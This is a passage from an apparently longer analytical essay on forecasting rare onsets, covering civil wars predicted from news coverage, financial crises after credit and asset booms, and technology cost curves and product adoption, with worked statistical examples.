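The 0.79 is a rough figure for two reasons. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.86, roughly the width expected from fifty or sixty onsets. The score also depends heavily on the method. On the hard cases, with both kinds of information, a neural network had an AUC of 0.54, a simple regression 0.64, and adaptive boosting 0.81. Mueller and Rauh chose each method's settings using data from before the test period, but they made the random forest their main model partly because it did best in the test. A forecaster who had to commit to one method in 2005 could have done much worse.

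### Why less news about trade is a warning

The terror topic takes up almost twice as much of the news before a hard onset as in a peaceful month. Religion also takes up more of the news before hard onsets, though not before onsets in general. The economy, trade, transport and international relations take up less.

The fall is partly arithmetic, because the shares must add up to 100% and more news about bombings leaves less room for everything else. The ordinary topics also help the forest assess countries recovering from conflict. After Angola's ceasefire in 2002, coverage of violence dropped quickly, while economic news took several years to return. A model based only on violent words would have treated Angola in 2003 much like a country that had always been peaceful. The forest also uses plentiful news about trade and finance as evidence of low risk, which reduces its false alarms.

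The news topics did better than the variables researchers use more often. On the countries and months with every kind of data, a standard set (child mortality, political institutions and wars in neighbouring countries) had an AUC of 0.69 on the hard cases, against 0.82 for the news. In a similar comparison, the prices of 60 commodities reached 0.66 and the news 0.77. Commodity prices are central to recent research on what causes civil wars, but a real cause can still contribute little to a forecast.

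### What an AUC of 0.79 is worth

An AUC doesn't determine how many warnings are right, but we can get a reasonable estimate with the common assumption that the risk scores of onsets and of quiet months follow bell curves with the same spread. The results below use an AUC of 0.79, a base rate of 0.2% a month and 150 long-peaceful countries.

| Share of quiet months with a false alarm | Share of onsets caught | Warnings per year | Share of warnings that are right |
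|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 18 | 2.3% |
| 10% | 44% | 181 | 0.9% |
| 38% | 80% | 690 | 0.4% |

A random warning would be right 0.2% of the time. The warnings in the middle row are right more than four times as often, but there are still 112 false alarms for every onset caught.

Monthly scoring understates the model's accuracy a little, because it counts a warning that comes five months early as five false alarms. The forecasts for Tunisia and Cameroon stayed above the level at which Mueller and Rauh would recommend action for a long time before violence broke out. The base rate is also about twelve times higher over a year than over a month. With the news model's twelve-month AUC of 0.73 and false alarms in 10% of quiet cases, about one warning in thirteen would be correct under the same assumption.

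Later results are somewhat better. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes a version of the system, updated monthly on a public website. It counts an armed conflict when deaths in a month reach 0.5 per million inhabitants, which is 50 in a country of 100 million. For countries with five years of peace, a cutoff that catches 20% of onsets within a year produces warnings that are right about 20% of the time. For all onsets, a cutoff that catches half produces warnings that are right more than 80% of the time. Performance held up from 2010 to 2022, through the Arab Spring and the pandemic, when news coverage changed completely.

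News coverage helps with the hard problem but doesn't solve it. A foreign ministry could reasonably use the forecasts to decide which twenty quiet countries its analysts should read about this month. It couldn't use them to decide where to send mediators next week, unless it could tolerate many false alarms. The list would also miss some countries, such as Belarus, where the model gave no warning before people died in the August 2020 crackdown on protests against a disputed election.

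### Where, but not when

An AUC compares any onset with any quiet month anywhere in the world, so a model can score well by identifying fragile countries, even if it can't predict when they will break down. The standard variables, which change slowly, probably get most of their AUC of 0.69 this way, and the news must get some of its score this way too. Mueller and Rauh found that many of the shifts in news topics before onsets remain after allowing for fixed differences between countries, so at least part of the signal is about timing, but they don't report how much.

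In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2022) tested forecasting models in Colombia and Indonesia, two countries with exceptionally good records. They combined two decades of detailed local data on different kinds of violence with hundreds of annual risk factors, and used several machine-learning methods to forecast violence a year ahead. The models reliably identified places where violence was high year after year, but did poorly at predicting new outbreaks and escalations. Detailed histories of violence were the best predictors, though social and economic data were a good substitute. Bazzi and colleagues concluded that even data this detailed are not enough for a workable early-warning system.

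If missing data were the main problem, these two countries should have been exceptions. Their result makes it less likely that more surveys and censuses would be enough, though there might still be a better signal elsewhere, such as in the news.

The war in Ethiopia's Tigray region is a good example of a missed start. Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in 2018, began liberal reforms and made peace with Eritrea, for which he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2019. Foreign governments mostly thought the country was becoming calmer. In November 2020 he sent troops into Tigray, and the war that followed was one of the deadliest of this century.

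Ethiopia was not a hard case in the ten-year sense, because government forces were still fighting Oromo rebels and killings between ethnic communities had continued. Any model that used conflict history would have correctly rated the country as at risk in 2020, but the rating would have been little help because it would have been the same in 2018 and 2019. The important change in 2020 was that a quarrel between the federal government and Tigray's ruling party was about to become a far larger war than the one already going on. A yes-or-no measure of whether anyone was killed in conflict in Ethiopia in a given month might not even have changed when that war began.

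Big wars often begin as a jump from smaller violence, which makes some of them easier to forecast. Mueller and Rauh repeated their test for months with at least 50 deaths, in countries that had gone ten years without one. The model using conflict history, which now included the current number of deaths, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the news and 0.86 for both together. The history was useful again because there had often already been a few deaths in these countries.

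But knowing that small-scale violence can grow is different from predicting when it will. Mueller and colleagues also forecast whether deaths per head over the next three months would move into a higher or a lower band. The band stayed the same in 89% of nearly 24,000 cases. Their main model correctly classified 71% of the escalations and 87% of the steady cases. Because steady cases were so common, the 13% it misclassified came to about 2,800, compared with about 950 correctly classified escalations. It identified only 7% of the de-escalations. A version that used only the news caught 82% of the escalations and 19% of the de-escalations, but it misclassified almost half of the steady cases. At least for these models, predicting turning points in a war is evidently more like predicting its onset than predicting the ordinary course of the fighting.

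### Wars between states

Mueller and colleagues don't try to forecast invasions, but news coverage gives some warning of wars between states too. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) reported that weekly counts of conflict news, covering every country since 1902, tend to rise well before such wars. It said the counts could be used to predict a war's onset within the next few months with up to 85% confidence, and that there were signs more than a year ahead.

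The 85% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the news was equally alarming and no war followed. Coverage can rise before almost every war even if most rises in coverage are not followed by war. The result fits Gartzke's expectation that outsiders would learn to see crises coming but struggle to tell which would end in war.

*Catching the trigger*, a study that adds automated counts of news events to other data on pairs of countries, has a related problem because onsets are rare. It covers 1995 to 2014 and defines an onset as the start of a militarised dispute, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as wars. Peaceful months far outnumber the rest, so the researchers discarded most of them. This left 9,736 cases, half peace and half conflict, with 830 onsets, or about one in twelve. In the full set, about 190 countries form some 18,000 pairs, or 4.3 million pair-months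 over twenty years, so the real rate is nearer one in 5,000. If a model caught 80% of onsets and raised false alarms in 10% of the other cases, about 43% of its warnings would be right on the reduced data, but only about one in 650 would be right across all pair-months. Discarding peaceful cases is a sensible way to train a model, but any precision measured on the remaining cases needs converting to the real rate before anyone relies on it.

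### Models built for onsets

Most new models still rely on the conflict trap. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes measures of past fatalities as the most powerful predictors available. Schincariol's method in *The geometry of conflict* forecasts only for map zones that had deaths in the previous twelve months, so it can't predict fighting anywhere else. This restriction reduces overall accuracy only a little, because most future deaths occur in the same zones.

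Frank (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Conflict Emergence*, instead designed a model for onsets. She argues that poverty or bad government rarely leads straight to war. People protest or riot first, or a rebel group spends years recruiting and stealing weapons, and some of these confrontations then escalate. Her model, the "Onset catcher", follows the same two steps. Random forests estimate the risk of six kinds of unrest and low-level violence from a country's history, population, geography, economy and politics, and the model combines the six into one risk. If that risk was below 0.35 in the previous month, the model forecasts zero deaths. About 12% of country-months reach this threshold, and another random forest forecasts the number of deaths for those.

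Frank tested the Onset catcher against VIEWS on 168 countries in 2022 and 2023. She scored each model by the share of onsets it forecast to within three months, averaged over countries. VIEWS scored zero and the Onset catcher 0.054. A model that predicted deaths from the background conditions without the step through unrest scored 0.006. The Onset catcher had a larger overall error than VIEWS and often forecast far too many deaths, but it had some success with the outbreaks in Sudan and Israel in 2023.

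The comparison with the direct model is decent evidence that unrest is a useful intermediate step. The comparison with VIEWS is weaker evidence, because a model gets credit only when its forecast goes from zero deaths one month to more than zero the next. The Onset catcher's hurdle produces these jumps automatically, but a system that gradually raises a country's risk from low to moderate gets no credit. The score also doesn't penalise false alarms. A rule that forecast a new outbreak in every country every seventh month would catch every onset, because one of its forecasts would always fall within three months of the real outbreak. An onset here needs only one month without deaths before it, so many of these onsets are relapses, which the conflict trap already makes easy to expect.

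The case of Israel also shows that a model can be right for doubtful reasons. Frank suggests that the mass protests of 2023 may have contributed to the war by distracting the government, which an armed group could exploit. But the protesters were Israelis opposing changes to their courts, and the attack came from Hamas in Gaza. The data also count events in the Palestinian territories under Israel, so earlier violence there could have raised the estimated risk even without the protests.

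In another chapter, Frank and Thomas Chadefaux studied how protests develop over time and found three patterns that tend to come before many deaths: a gradual rise, a sharp fall after a busy period, and a fall followed by a recovery. Adding these patterns to protest counts improved forecasts. A single spike usually came before few deaths. Because both rising and falling protest can precede many deaths, few patterns are reassuring, and Frank and Chadefaux say the line between dangerous and harmless patterns is blurred.

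Many of the false alarms were probably reasonable warnings. Lesotho had a deep political crisis in 2014, with gunfire in the capital and what many called an attempted coup. Mueller and Rauh's model showed a higher risk for months. UCDP recorded no onset, but an analyst would have been right to raise the alarm that summer. In *The Straw that Broke the Camel's Back*, Wannefors, Frank and Schincariol (2026) try to separate such close calls from true onsets. They match a country's recent pattern of low-level violence to similar past patterns and check whether those led to war or faded away. They report that some situations consistently led to conflict while others stayed limited, and that using this difference improved onset forecasts a year ahead, though they call these results preliminary.

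If that holds up, it would directly address false alarms, the main way the hard problem makes forecasts worse. It would help less with a country like Belarus in 2020, which had hardly any earlier violence to match.

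## Back-tests on financial crises

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) found that the chance of a crisis within three years was about 40% after a joint boom in credit and asset prices, compared with about 7% in normal times. This is the best evidence against a sharp split between predicting how crises start and predicting how they spread. It also contradicts the view of many officials who handled the 2008 crisis, including Timothy Geithner, who became US Treasury Secretary in 2009 and later wrote that "financial crises cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted".

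### Booms that end in crises

The data cover 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. The crisis dates come from earlier work by Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong. They count a crisis when bank shares fall more than 30% from their peak and many banks fail, or when lenders pull out short-term funding in a panic. A crisis begins in 4% of country-years, and the sample contains 50 crises. The rates in two other lists are 2.6% and 3.6%, and the three lists also differ on dates. British crises start in 1973, 1991 and 2008 in one list and in 1974, 1991 and 2007 in another, while the third adds 1984 and 1995.

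Greenwood and colleagues define two kinds of boom, which they call red zones. A country is in a business boom if, over the past three years, business debt grew by more than 9 percentage points of GDP and share prices rose by more than about 30% after inflation. These cutoffs mark the top fifth of all country-years for debt growth and the top third for prices. A country is in a household boom if household debt grew by more than 7.6 points of GDP and house prices rose by more than about 13%.

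| Chance that a crisis begins within | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a business boom | 13% | 27% | 45% | 48% |
| After middling business debt and share price growth | 5% | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| After a household boom | 14% | 26% | 37% | 41% |
| After middling household debt and house price growth | 3% | 3% | 3% | 7% |

Fast growth in business debt combined with strong share prices raises the chance of a crisis much more than either does alone. The chance of a crisis within three years was 19% after fast debt growth with weak share prices, and 11% after strong share prices with ordinary debt growth. Economists in the tradition of Charles Kindleberger and Hyman Minsky explain this by over-optimism. Lenders who expect good times to last lend too freely, the loans push up prices, and the higher prices seem to justify the loans. The process reverses when conditions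 turn out worse than expected. Earlier studies that looked only at credit growth found a weaker signal, partly because they averaged dangerous booms with harmless ones.

The researchers chose their rule around 2020, knowing what had happened in 2008, so they checked in several ways whether their results depended on hindsight. When they ended the analysis in 2000, the business result barely changed and the household result got stronger. They also recalculated the cutoffs each year using only earlier data, as an official at the time would have had to. This lowered the estimated extra risk of a crisis from 38 points to 34 in a business boom and from 30 to 24 in a household boom. The idea also predates the 2008 crisis. In 2002, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, showed that rapid growth in credit and asset prices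 had predicted banking crises in 34 countries.

A more serious limit is the small amount of independent evidence. The 75 country-years of business boom come from far fewer separate booms, because a boom usually lasts several years. Denmark was in one in 2005, 2006 and 2007, and its 2008 crisis counts as a correct prediction for all three years. Many of the booms also ended in the same worldwide crisis. When Greenwood and colleagues allow for this overlap, the t-statistic (the size of an effect relative to its uncertainty) in one of their main tests falls from 5.6 to 3.1. The effect is still statistically significant, but the 45% could easily have been 30% or 60%. The household signal also added almost nothing in developing countries, though there were only 106 country-years to test it on.

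### Within three years, but which year?

If either kind of boom counts as a warning, 32 of the 50 crises had one in the three years before they began, and 18 (36%) did not. A crisis followed within three years in 61 of the 170 country-years with a warning. The first warning came on average 3.6 years before the crisis.

The warning leaves officials plenty of time to prepare, but they may have to wait years for the crisis. The United States was in a household boom from 2002 to 2006. The estimated chance of a crisis within three years, allowing for booms in other countries, was 31% at the start and 51% at the end. An official who believed the signal in 2002 would have looked wrong for five years. Severe contractions, meaning falls in GDP of about 2% or more, were also slow to follow business booms. No country in the sample had one in the year after a business boom, but 40% had one within four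 years.

The table also shows that the signal gives little information about when a crisis will start. Within three years, 45% of business booms ended in a crisis, about 13% in the first year, 13% in the second and 19% in the third. The risk rises when the boom appears and stays high for about three years, but the signal does not identify the year of the crisis, let alone the month. This is roughly what one would expect if, as economists argue, traders quickly remove any public signal of when a crash will happen.

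To compare these figures with the work on civil war, they can be converted to monthly rates. Spread evenly, a 45% chance over three years is about 1.7% a month, and a 7% chance is about 0.2% a month, the same rate at which Mueller and Rauh found war breaking out in countries with ten years of peace. Even during a boom, an alarm predicting a crisis the next month would be wrong about 59 times in 60. The AUC for the boom signals is between 0.74 and 0.77, close to the 0.71 to 0.79 for forecasts of war in long-peaceful countries based on newspapers, so financial crises are not obviously easier to rank by risk than these hard cases of war. Much of the apparent difference in predictability comes from forecasting over three years instead of one month.

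Financial forecasting models miss how crises start on a scale of months, but mostly not on a scale of several years, because the relevant vulnerability, debt, builds up slowly and is recorded in the national accounts. In terms of the self-exciting model, the background rate changes over time, and economists can measure part of the change.

Lowering the cutoffs catches more crises but also produces more false alarms. With a looser definition (the top two-fifths for debt growth and the top two-thirds for prices), a warning came before 41 of the 50 crises. But only 20% of the warnings were right, and 59% of ordinary years also had a warning in the three years before them. Seven of the nine crises still missed came soon after an earlier crisis, such as Japan's in 1997 and 2001 and Portugal's in 2011 and 2014. In civil wars, by contrast, a recent war is the best warning of another. After a banking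 crisis, credit and prices have already fallen, so a model that looks for booms gives no warning, even though the country's banks may still be weak. Forecasting relapses would require other indicators, such as the state of the banks' balance sheets.

Some missed crises came from abroad. Germany had no boom of its own in 2007, but a third of the countries in the sample were in a business boom and slightly more were in a household boom. Adding those worldwide shares to the model gave Germany a 37% chance of a crisis within three years, and its crisis came in 2008. This was the onset of Germany's crisis but part of a crisis spreading across the world, and the model caught it by measuring that spread.

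### Earlier warning systems

Economists began trying to build warning systems for financial crises in the 1990s, mostly for currency crises, in which a currency suddenly loses much of its value or the central bank spends heavily to defend it. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed what became known as the signals approach. It tracks about fifteen monthly indicators, including exports, foreign reserves and the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for inflation). When an indicator crosses a threshold, for instance when export growth falls into the worst tenth of the country's history, it counts as a signal that a crisis may come within 24 months.

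The researchers set each threshold to minimise the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false positive rate (the share of quiet months with a signal) divided by the true positive rate (the share of pre-crisis months with one). A warning multiplies the odds of a crisis by the inverse of this ratio, so a warning from an indicator with a ratio of 0.5 doubles the odds, and an indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless.

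The Asian crisis of 1997, which began with the fall of the Thai baht, was an unusually fair test of forecasting models because the models already existed. Berg and Pattillo (1999) examined how much three of them would have helped someone using them in late 1996. Two gave no useful forecasts, and the third, the signals approach, was somewhat informative but not reliable. Kaminsky (1998), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, studied 102 crises in 20 countries and rejected the claim that the Asian crises were of a new type that nobody could have forecast, because they struck economies already in distress, as earlier crises had.

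Edison, working at the US Federal Reserve, extended the signals approach in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and reported that it anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well. A later review, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, describes the same work as confirming that the approach can identify vulnerability, but with many false alarms and no ability to predict the exact timing. Both results can be right, since distress raises the risk of a crisis without fixing its date.

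The BIS built its own indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap, on the work of Borio and Lowe. The gap is the ratio of private credit to GDP minus that ratio's long-run trend, so if credit is 170% of GDP and the trend is 158%, the gap is 12 points. International banking rules use the gap as a guide for how much extra capital banks should hold in good times. The extra capital starts at a gap of 2 points and reaches its maximum at 10. In a comparison of many indicators, the BIS economists Mathias Drehmann and Mikael Juselius found that the gap gave the best warning at long horizons, while the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt did better close to the crisis. The second finding suggests that forecasters can time crises to some extent, though "close" here still means a year or two ahead.

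The gap's trend depends on where the data end, so today's estimate of the gap changes once later data arrive. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl of the Federal Reserve found that revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself. The red zone avoids this problem because it uses three-year changes instead of a trend.

Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel reached the most discouraging result. They measured how badly 107 countries suffered in 2008 by combining changes in GDP, share prices, exchange rates and credit ratings. They then looked for causes in data from 2006 and earlier, such as bank regulation, house prices, trade deficits and reserves. Most of the causes economists usually cite had no clear link to how badly a country suffered. They concluded that early-warning systems deserved scepticism, because a system that can't predict where a crisis will strike is unlikely to predict when.

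Rose and Spiegel's study tested how well national indicators predicted the damage to other countries from a crisis that had already begun in the United States in 2007. The indicators failed, but this is evidence about how crises spread, although the study is often read as showing that their onset is unpredictable. The study's design explains part of the failure. Rose and Spiegel deliberately left out contagion between countries, which was how Germany got its crisis. A fall in the exchange rate is also an ambiguous measure of damage, because it can reflect panic in one country and help exports in another. Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos, using other measures, found that countries with larger reserves in 2007 did better. Still, if a banking crisis started today, the evidence gives little reason to trust a ranking of which countries it would hurt most.

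### Forecasting turbulence

Another kind of propagation is much easier to forecast. Large moves in share prices tend to follow large moves, in either direction, and quiet days follow quiet days. Robert Engle put this into a model in 1982, and Tim Bollerslev extended it in 1986 to the version now in general use, GARCH(1,1). (The letters stand for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, or roughly "variance that depends on its own past".) With $r_t$ for today's return in per cent, the forecast variance of tomorrow's return is

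$$\sigma^2_{t+1}=\omega+\alpha r_t^2+\beta\sigma_t^2$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the model's variance forecast for today. As in a Hawkes process, the forecast has a constant background level, $\omega$, and each shock adds an amount that then fades.

With $\omega$ = 0.02, $\alpha$ = 0.10 and $\beta$ = 0.88, which are typical for daily share prices, the long-run variance is 0.02/(1 − 0.98) = 1, so the standard deviation, the size of an ordinary day's move, is 1%. If the market falls 5% on a day when the forecast is at this level, the model raises its forecast only afterwards. The next day's variance is 0.02 + 0.10 × 25 + 0.88 × 1 = 3.4, and the forecast for an ordinary move rises from 1% to 1.8%. The excess variance then shrinks by 2% a day, so about half of it remains after 34 trading days, or seven weeks.

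Christian Brownlees, Robert Engle and Bryan Kelly compared models of this family on share indices and currencies, and checked whether they broke down after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. To their surprise, day-ahead forecasts came close to the turbulence that followed, and even with month-ahead forecasts, the turbulence stayed within the range that a risk manager should allow for at the 1% level. The models would not have helped at longer horizons, because they always forecast a gradual return to normal.

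March 2020 shows how the forecasts lag. The table shows what the example model, with the same three numbers, would have forecast from the actual daily moves of the S&P 500 index of American shares, starting from an ordinary forecast of 1% on 24 February.

| Date in 2020 | Forecast size of an ordinary move | Actual move | Actual divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 1.0% | −3.4% | 3.4 |
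| 9 March | 2.6% | −7.6% | 3.0 |
| 12 March | 3.7% | −9.5% | 2.6 |
| 16 March | 5.2% | −12.0% | 2.3 |
| 17 March | 6.2% | +6.0% | 1.0 |
| 18 March | 6.1% | −5.2% | 0.9 |

Under a bell curve, the forecast for 24 February implied a fall that large about once in ten years. By 17 March the model was about right, but only because it had adjusted after repeatedly underestimating market moves, including after each escalation. Over the weekend of 7 and 8 March, for example, Italy locked down its north and Saudi Arabia began an oil price war. Friday 6 March had been fairly calm, so the forecast for Monday was slightly lower than the one for Friday. A version that gives extra weight to falls would have reacted faster, but it couldn't have predicted the weekend's events.

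Even so, 2.6% was a far better forecast for 9 March than the 1% of two weeks earlier. Methods that adapt more slowly did worse. Many banks estimate their largest likely daily loss from a year or more of past days, weighted equally, so a few volatile days barely change the estimate. In March 2020 losses exceeded these estimates so often that the Bank of England temporarily let banks offset the extra capital that the breaches would have required.

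GARCH models forecast the size of price moves but not their direction. On 13 March the S&P 500 rose 9.3%, between two of the worst falls in its history. The models also do not estimate the fall in output, which was part of the damage Rose and Spiegel struggled to explain.

### Borrowing for AI

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, is a current example of a warning about vulnerability. It describes the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that this makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's total. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments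 together exceed $4 trillion. Some of the borrowing runs through separate legal entities that the cloud companies support with leases and guarantees, which makes it harder to see who would bear a loss.

How AI spending is financed matters because losses on debt can do far more damage than losses on shares, as Bernanke's comparison of the dot-com and subprime losses suggests. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published in December, cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, about half of it funded from outside the companies, mostly with debt. It also judged American share prices to be close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. By the following July, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank thought that some vulnerabilities had worsened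 and that investors were using much more borrowed money to buy shares.

These bonds alone would not put the United States in the red zone under Greenwood and colleagues' rule. For that, business debt would have to grow by about 9% of GDP, or nearly $3 trillion, in three years. But other companies are borrowing too, and the statistics that the rule uses may not count leases and guarantees as debt.

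The Bank names a possible trigger, that investors might lower their expectations of AI revenue. They did so for a while in November, when companies in the Nasdaq share index lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week. Prices then partly recovered, and the Bank found little spillover into other markets. The Bank gives no date or probability for a crisis, so nobody can score its warning as a forecast.

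## Long-run records of technology: cost curves, adoption and sudden jumps

New technologies start and then spread, much as banking crises do. A product goes on sale, few people buy it for some years, and then sales suddenly multiply, while its cost may keep falling for decades. The take-off in sales and sudden jumps in performance far above trend correspond to onset, while falling costs and growing sales correspond to propagation. Cost records cover dozens of products, so researchers can back-test thousands of forecasts, whereas Greenwood and colleagues had only fifty financial crises to work with.

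### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage every year. Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying the cost of building aircraft. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed share each time total output to date doubles. With $c$ for cost, $t$ for time in years and $x$ for total output to date, the two laws are

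$$\text{Moore: } c=c_0e^{-mt}\qquad\qquad \text{Wright: } c=Bx^{-w}$$

If $w$ is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing, so the cost depends more on how much they have made than on how much time has passed.

Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart because output usually grows at a steady rate. Suppose each doubling of output to date cuts the cost by 20%, and output to date doubles every three years. The cost then falls by about 7% a year, which also fits Moore's law. The forecasts differ only if output growth changes. If output to date started doubling every eighteen months, Wright's law would predict a fall of about 14% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 7%.

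Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, back-tested six formulas of this kind on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind because output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula that combined the two laws was clearly over-fitted. It matched the past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

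The choice of technology affected forecast errors about ten times as much as the choice of formula. Errors also grew with the horizon, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 2.5% a year. For example, Moore's law, applied to data up to 2009, forecast that household solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 it forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of a factor of about five.

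Using both laws gives little protection against a bad forecast. In the back-tests in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law was again slightly more accurate, but when one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

### How far ahead the trend holds

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by the technology's average change plus a random shock, and the shock is permanent. The forecast starts from the latest cost and continues the average change of the past $m$ years. If $K$ is the usual size of the yearly shocks, the expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead, measured in units of $K^2$, is

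$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the $\tau^2/m$ term from error in estimating the average rate of change. When the forecast uses five past changes, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead. With 33 past changes, the ratio is about three and a half.

Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 back-test forecasts for 53 technologies, each made from six years of costs and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, because years of rapid cost decline tend to follow one another. Adding one parameter for this tendency made the model fit the errors, though the researchers chose its value using those same errors.

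The forecast for solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, was that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year. That gives a central estimate of about 15 cents in 2030, but the forecasting formula gives a 95% range from about 2 cents to more than a dollar. Although the size of the fall was very uncertain, the forecast gave only a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

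These results make the method look better than it would in real use. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14% a year. A forecaster partway through those records could not have known which technologies to leave out. So the test measures how well trends predict the costs of technologies that keep improving, but not how well anyone can identify those technologies in advance. For several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were also too low by a factor of about three.

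Forecasts for the technologies that did improve erred in both directions. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts tended to overestimate progress slightly when they looked more than eleven years ahead. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods that extend trends, describes a test on six energy technologies in which forecasts from experts, Moore's law and Wright's law all tended to underestimate progress.

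Fast-improving technologies are also the least predictable. The cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year, with yearly shocks of a similar size. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half a year, and an ordinary shock could more than double it relative to the trend or cut it by more than half.

### How a product spreads

In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Frank Bass proposed what became the standard model of adoption. Let $F$ be the share of eventual buyers who already own the product. The share of the remaining people who buy it in the next period is

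$$p+qF$$

Here $p$ is the pull of the product itself, for example through advertising, and $q$ is the influence of existing owners. As in a Hawkes process, $p$ acts as a background rate and each purchase makes others more likely, until no potential customers are left.

Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, a teaching note, give the example of a room temperature control unit with $p$ = 0.10, $q$ = 0.41 and 16 million eventual buyers. Applying the rule year by year gives these sales:

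| Year | Share of remaining people who buy | New buyers (millions) | Share who own one at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.6 | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 2.0 | 23% |
| 3 | 19% | 2.4 | 38% |
| 4 | 25% | 2.5 | 53% |
| 5 | 32% | 2.4 | 68% |
| 6 | 38% | 1.9 | 80% |

Sales peak in the fourth year, when imitation is strong and many people have yet to buy. Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven durable goods and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well.

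The Bass model works far less well on early sales, which show how fast sales are growing but almost nothing about where they will peak. Suppose one product has a million eventual buyers and $p$ = 0.02, and another has ten million and $p$ = 0.002, both with $q$ = 0.4. Each sells 20,000 units in its first year. In the third year they sell 37,000 and 39,000, and in the fourth 49,000 and 54,000, a gap that ordinary noise could hide. Yet sales of the first product peak at 110,000 in the ninth year, while sales of the second keep growing until the sixteenth, when they reach a million.

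The same problem appears in real data. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports that the estimated number of eventual buyers is often close to the number who have already bought. Across twelve innovations, each 10% rise in the number of buyers raised the estimated market by about 5% and $p$ by 15%, and lowered $q$ by 10%. Estimates from simulated sales that followed the Bass model exactly drifted in the same way, so a wrong model cannot be the whole explanation. In realistic conditions, a forecaster could underestimate the market by 20% and overestimate $q$ by 30%. Lilien and colleagues point out that by the time a company has enough sales data for good estimates, it has already made its critical investments.

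### Predicting the take-off

The Bass model also leaves out the start of adoption. It assumes some initial buyers without explaining how they come about, as Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010) point out in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*. Researchers often fitted the model only to sales from the take-off onwards, which helps to explain its good record.

Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied the take-off in *Will It Ever Fly?*, using 31 successful kinds of household product launched in the United States between 1898 and 1990. Sales typically stayed low for years and then rose by more than 400% on average. For products launched after the Second World War, the take-off came on average six years after launch, when 1.7% of the potential market had bought and the price had dropped to 63% of its original level. Their model estimated the chance of a take-off each year mainly from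 the price and the share of people who already owned the product. Its expected average error was 1.9 years for a forecast made at launch and 1.2 years for one made a year ahead.

That is a good forecast of an onset by the standards of war or financial crisis, partly because price, a main driver of take-off, changes slowly and visibly. If a product's price falls by 7% a year, it reaches 63% of its launch level after a little more than six years, so a cost curve can help to date a take-off. Credit booms are less useful for dating banking crises, since a boom narrowed the date only to within about three years.

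Golder and Tellis studied products that succeeded, so their model estimates when a product will take off if it ever does. A company launching a product also needs to know whether it will take off. Lilien and colleagues warn that the same bias affects anyone who forecasts a new product by analogy with old ones, because little is known about the sales of products that failed. Lower prices are also partly a result of higher sales, since companies can charge less once they sell more.

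Other information improves forecasts a little. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) found that products with a longer delay between development and launch had a lower $p$ and took longer to reach their peak. Using that delay improved forecasts early in a product's life. According to research reviewed by Peres and colleagues, products also tend to take off sooner after launch in countries that get them later, so some takeoffs are partly spread from abroad.

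Once sales have taken off, growth is more regular. Golder and Tellis (2004) found that sales typically rose 45% a year for eight years across 30 kinds of product. But in some markets sales slump after the early surge and only later pass their first peak, a pattern marketing researchers call a saddle. The smooth Bass curve does not allow for this slump and recovery.

### Jumps above the trend

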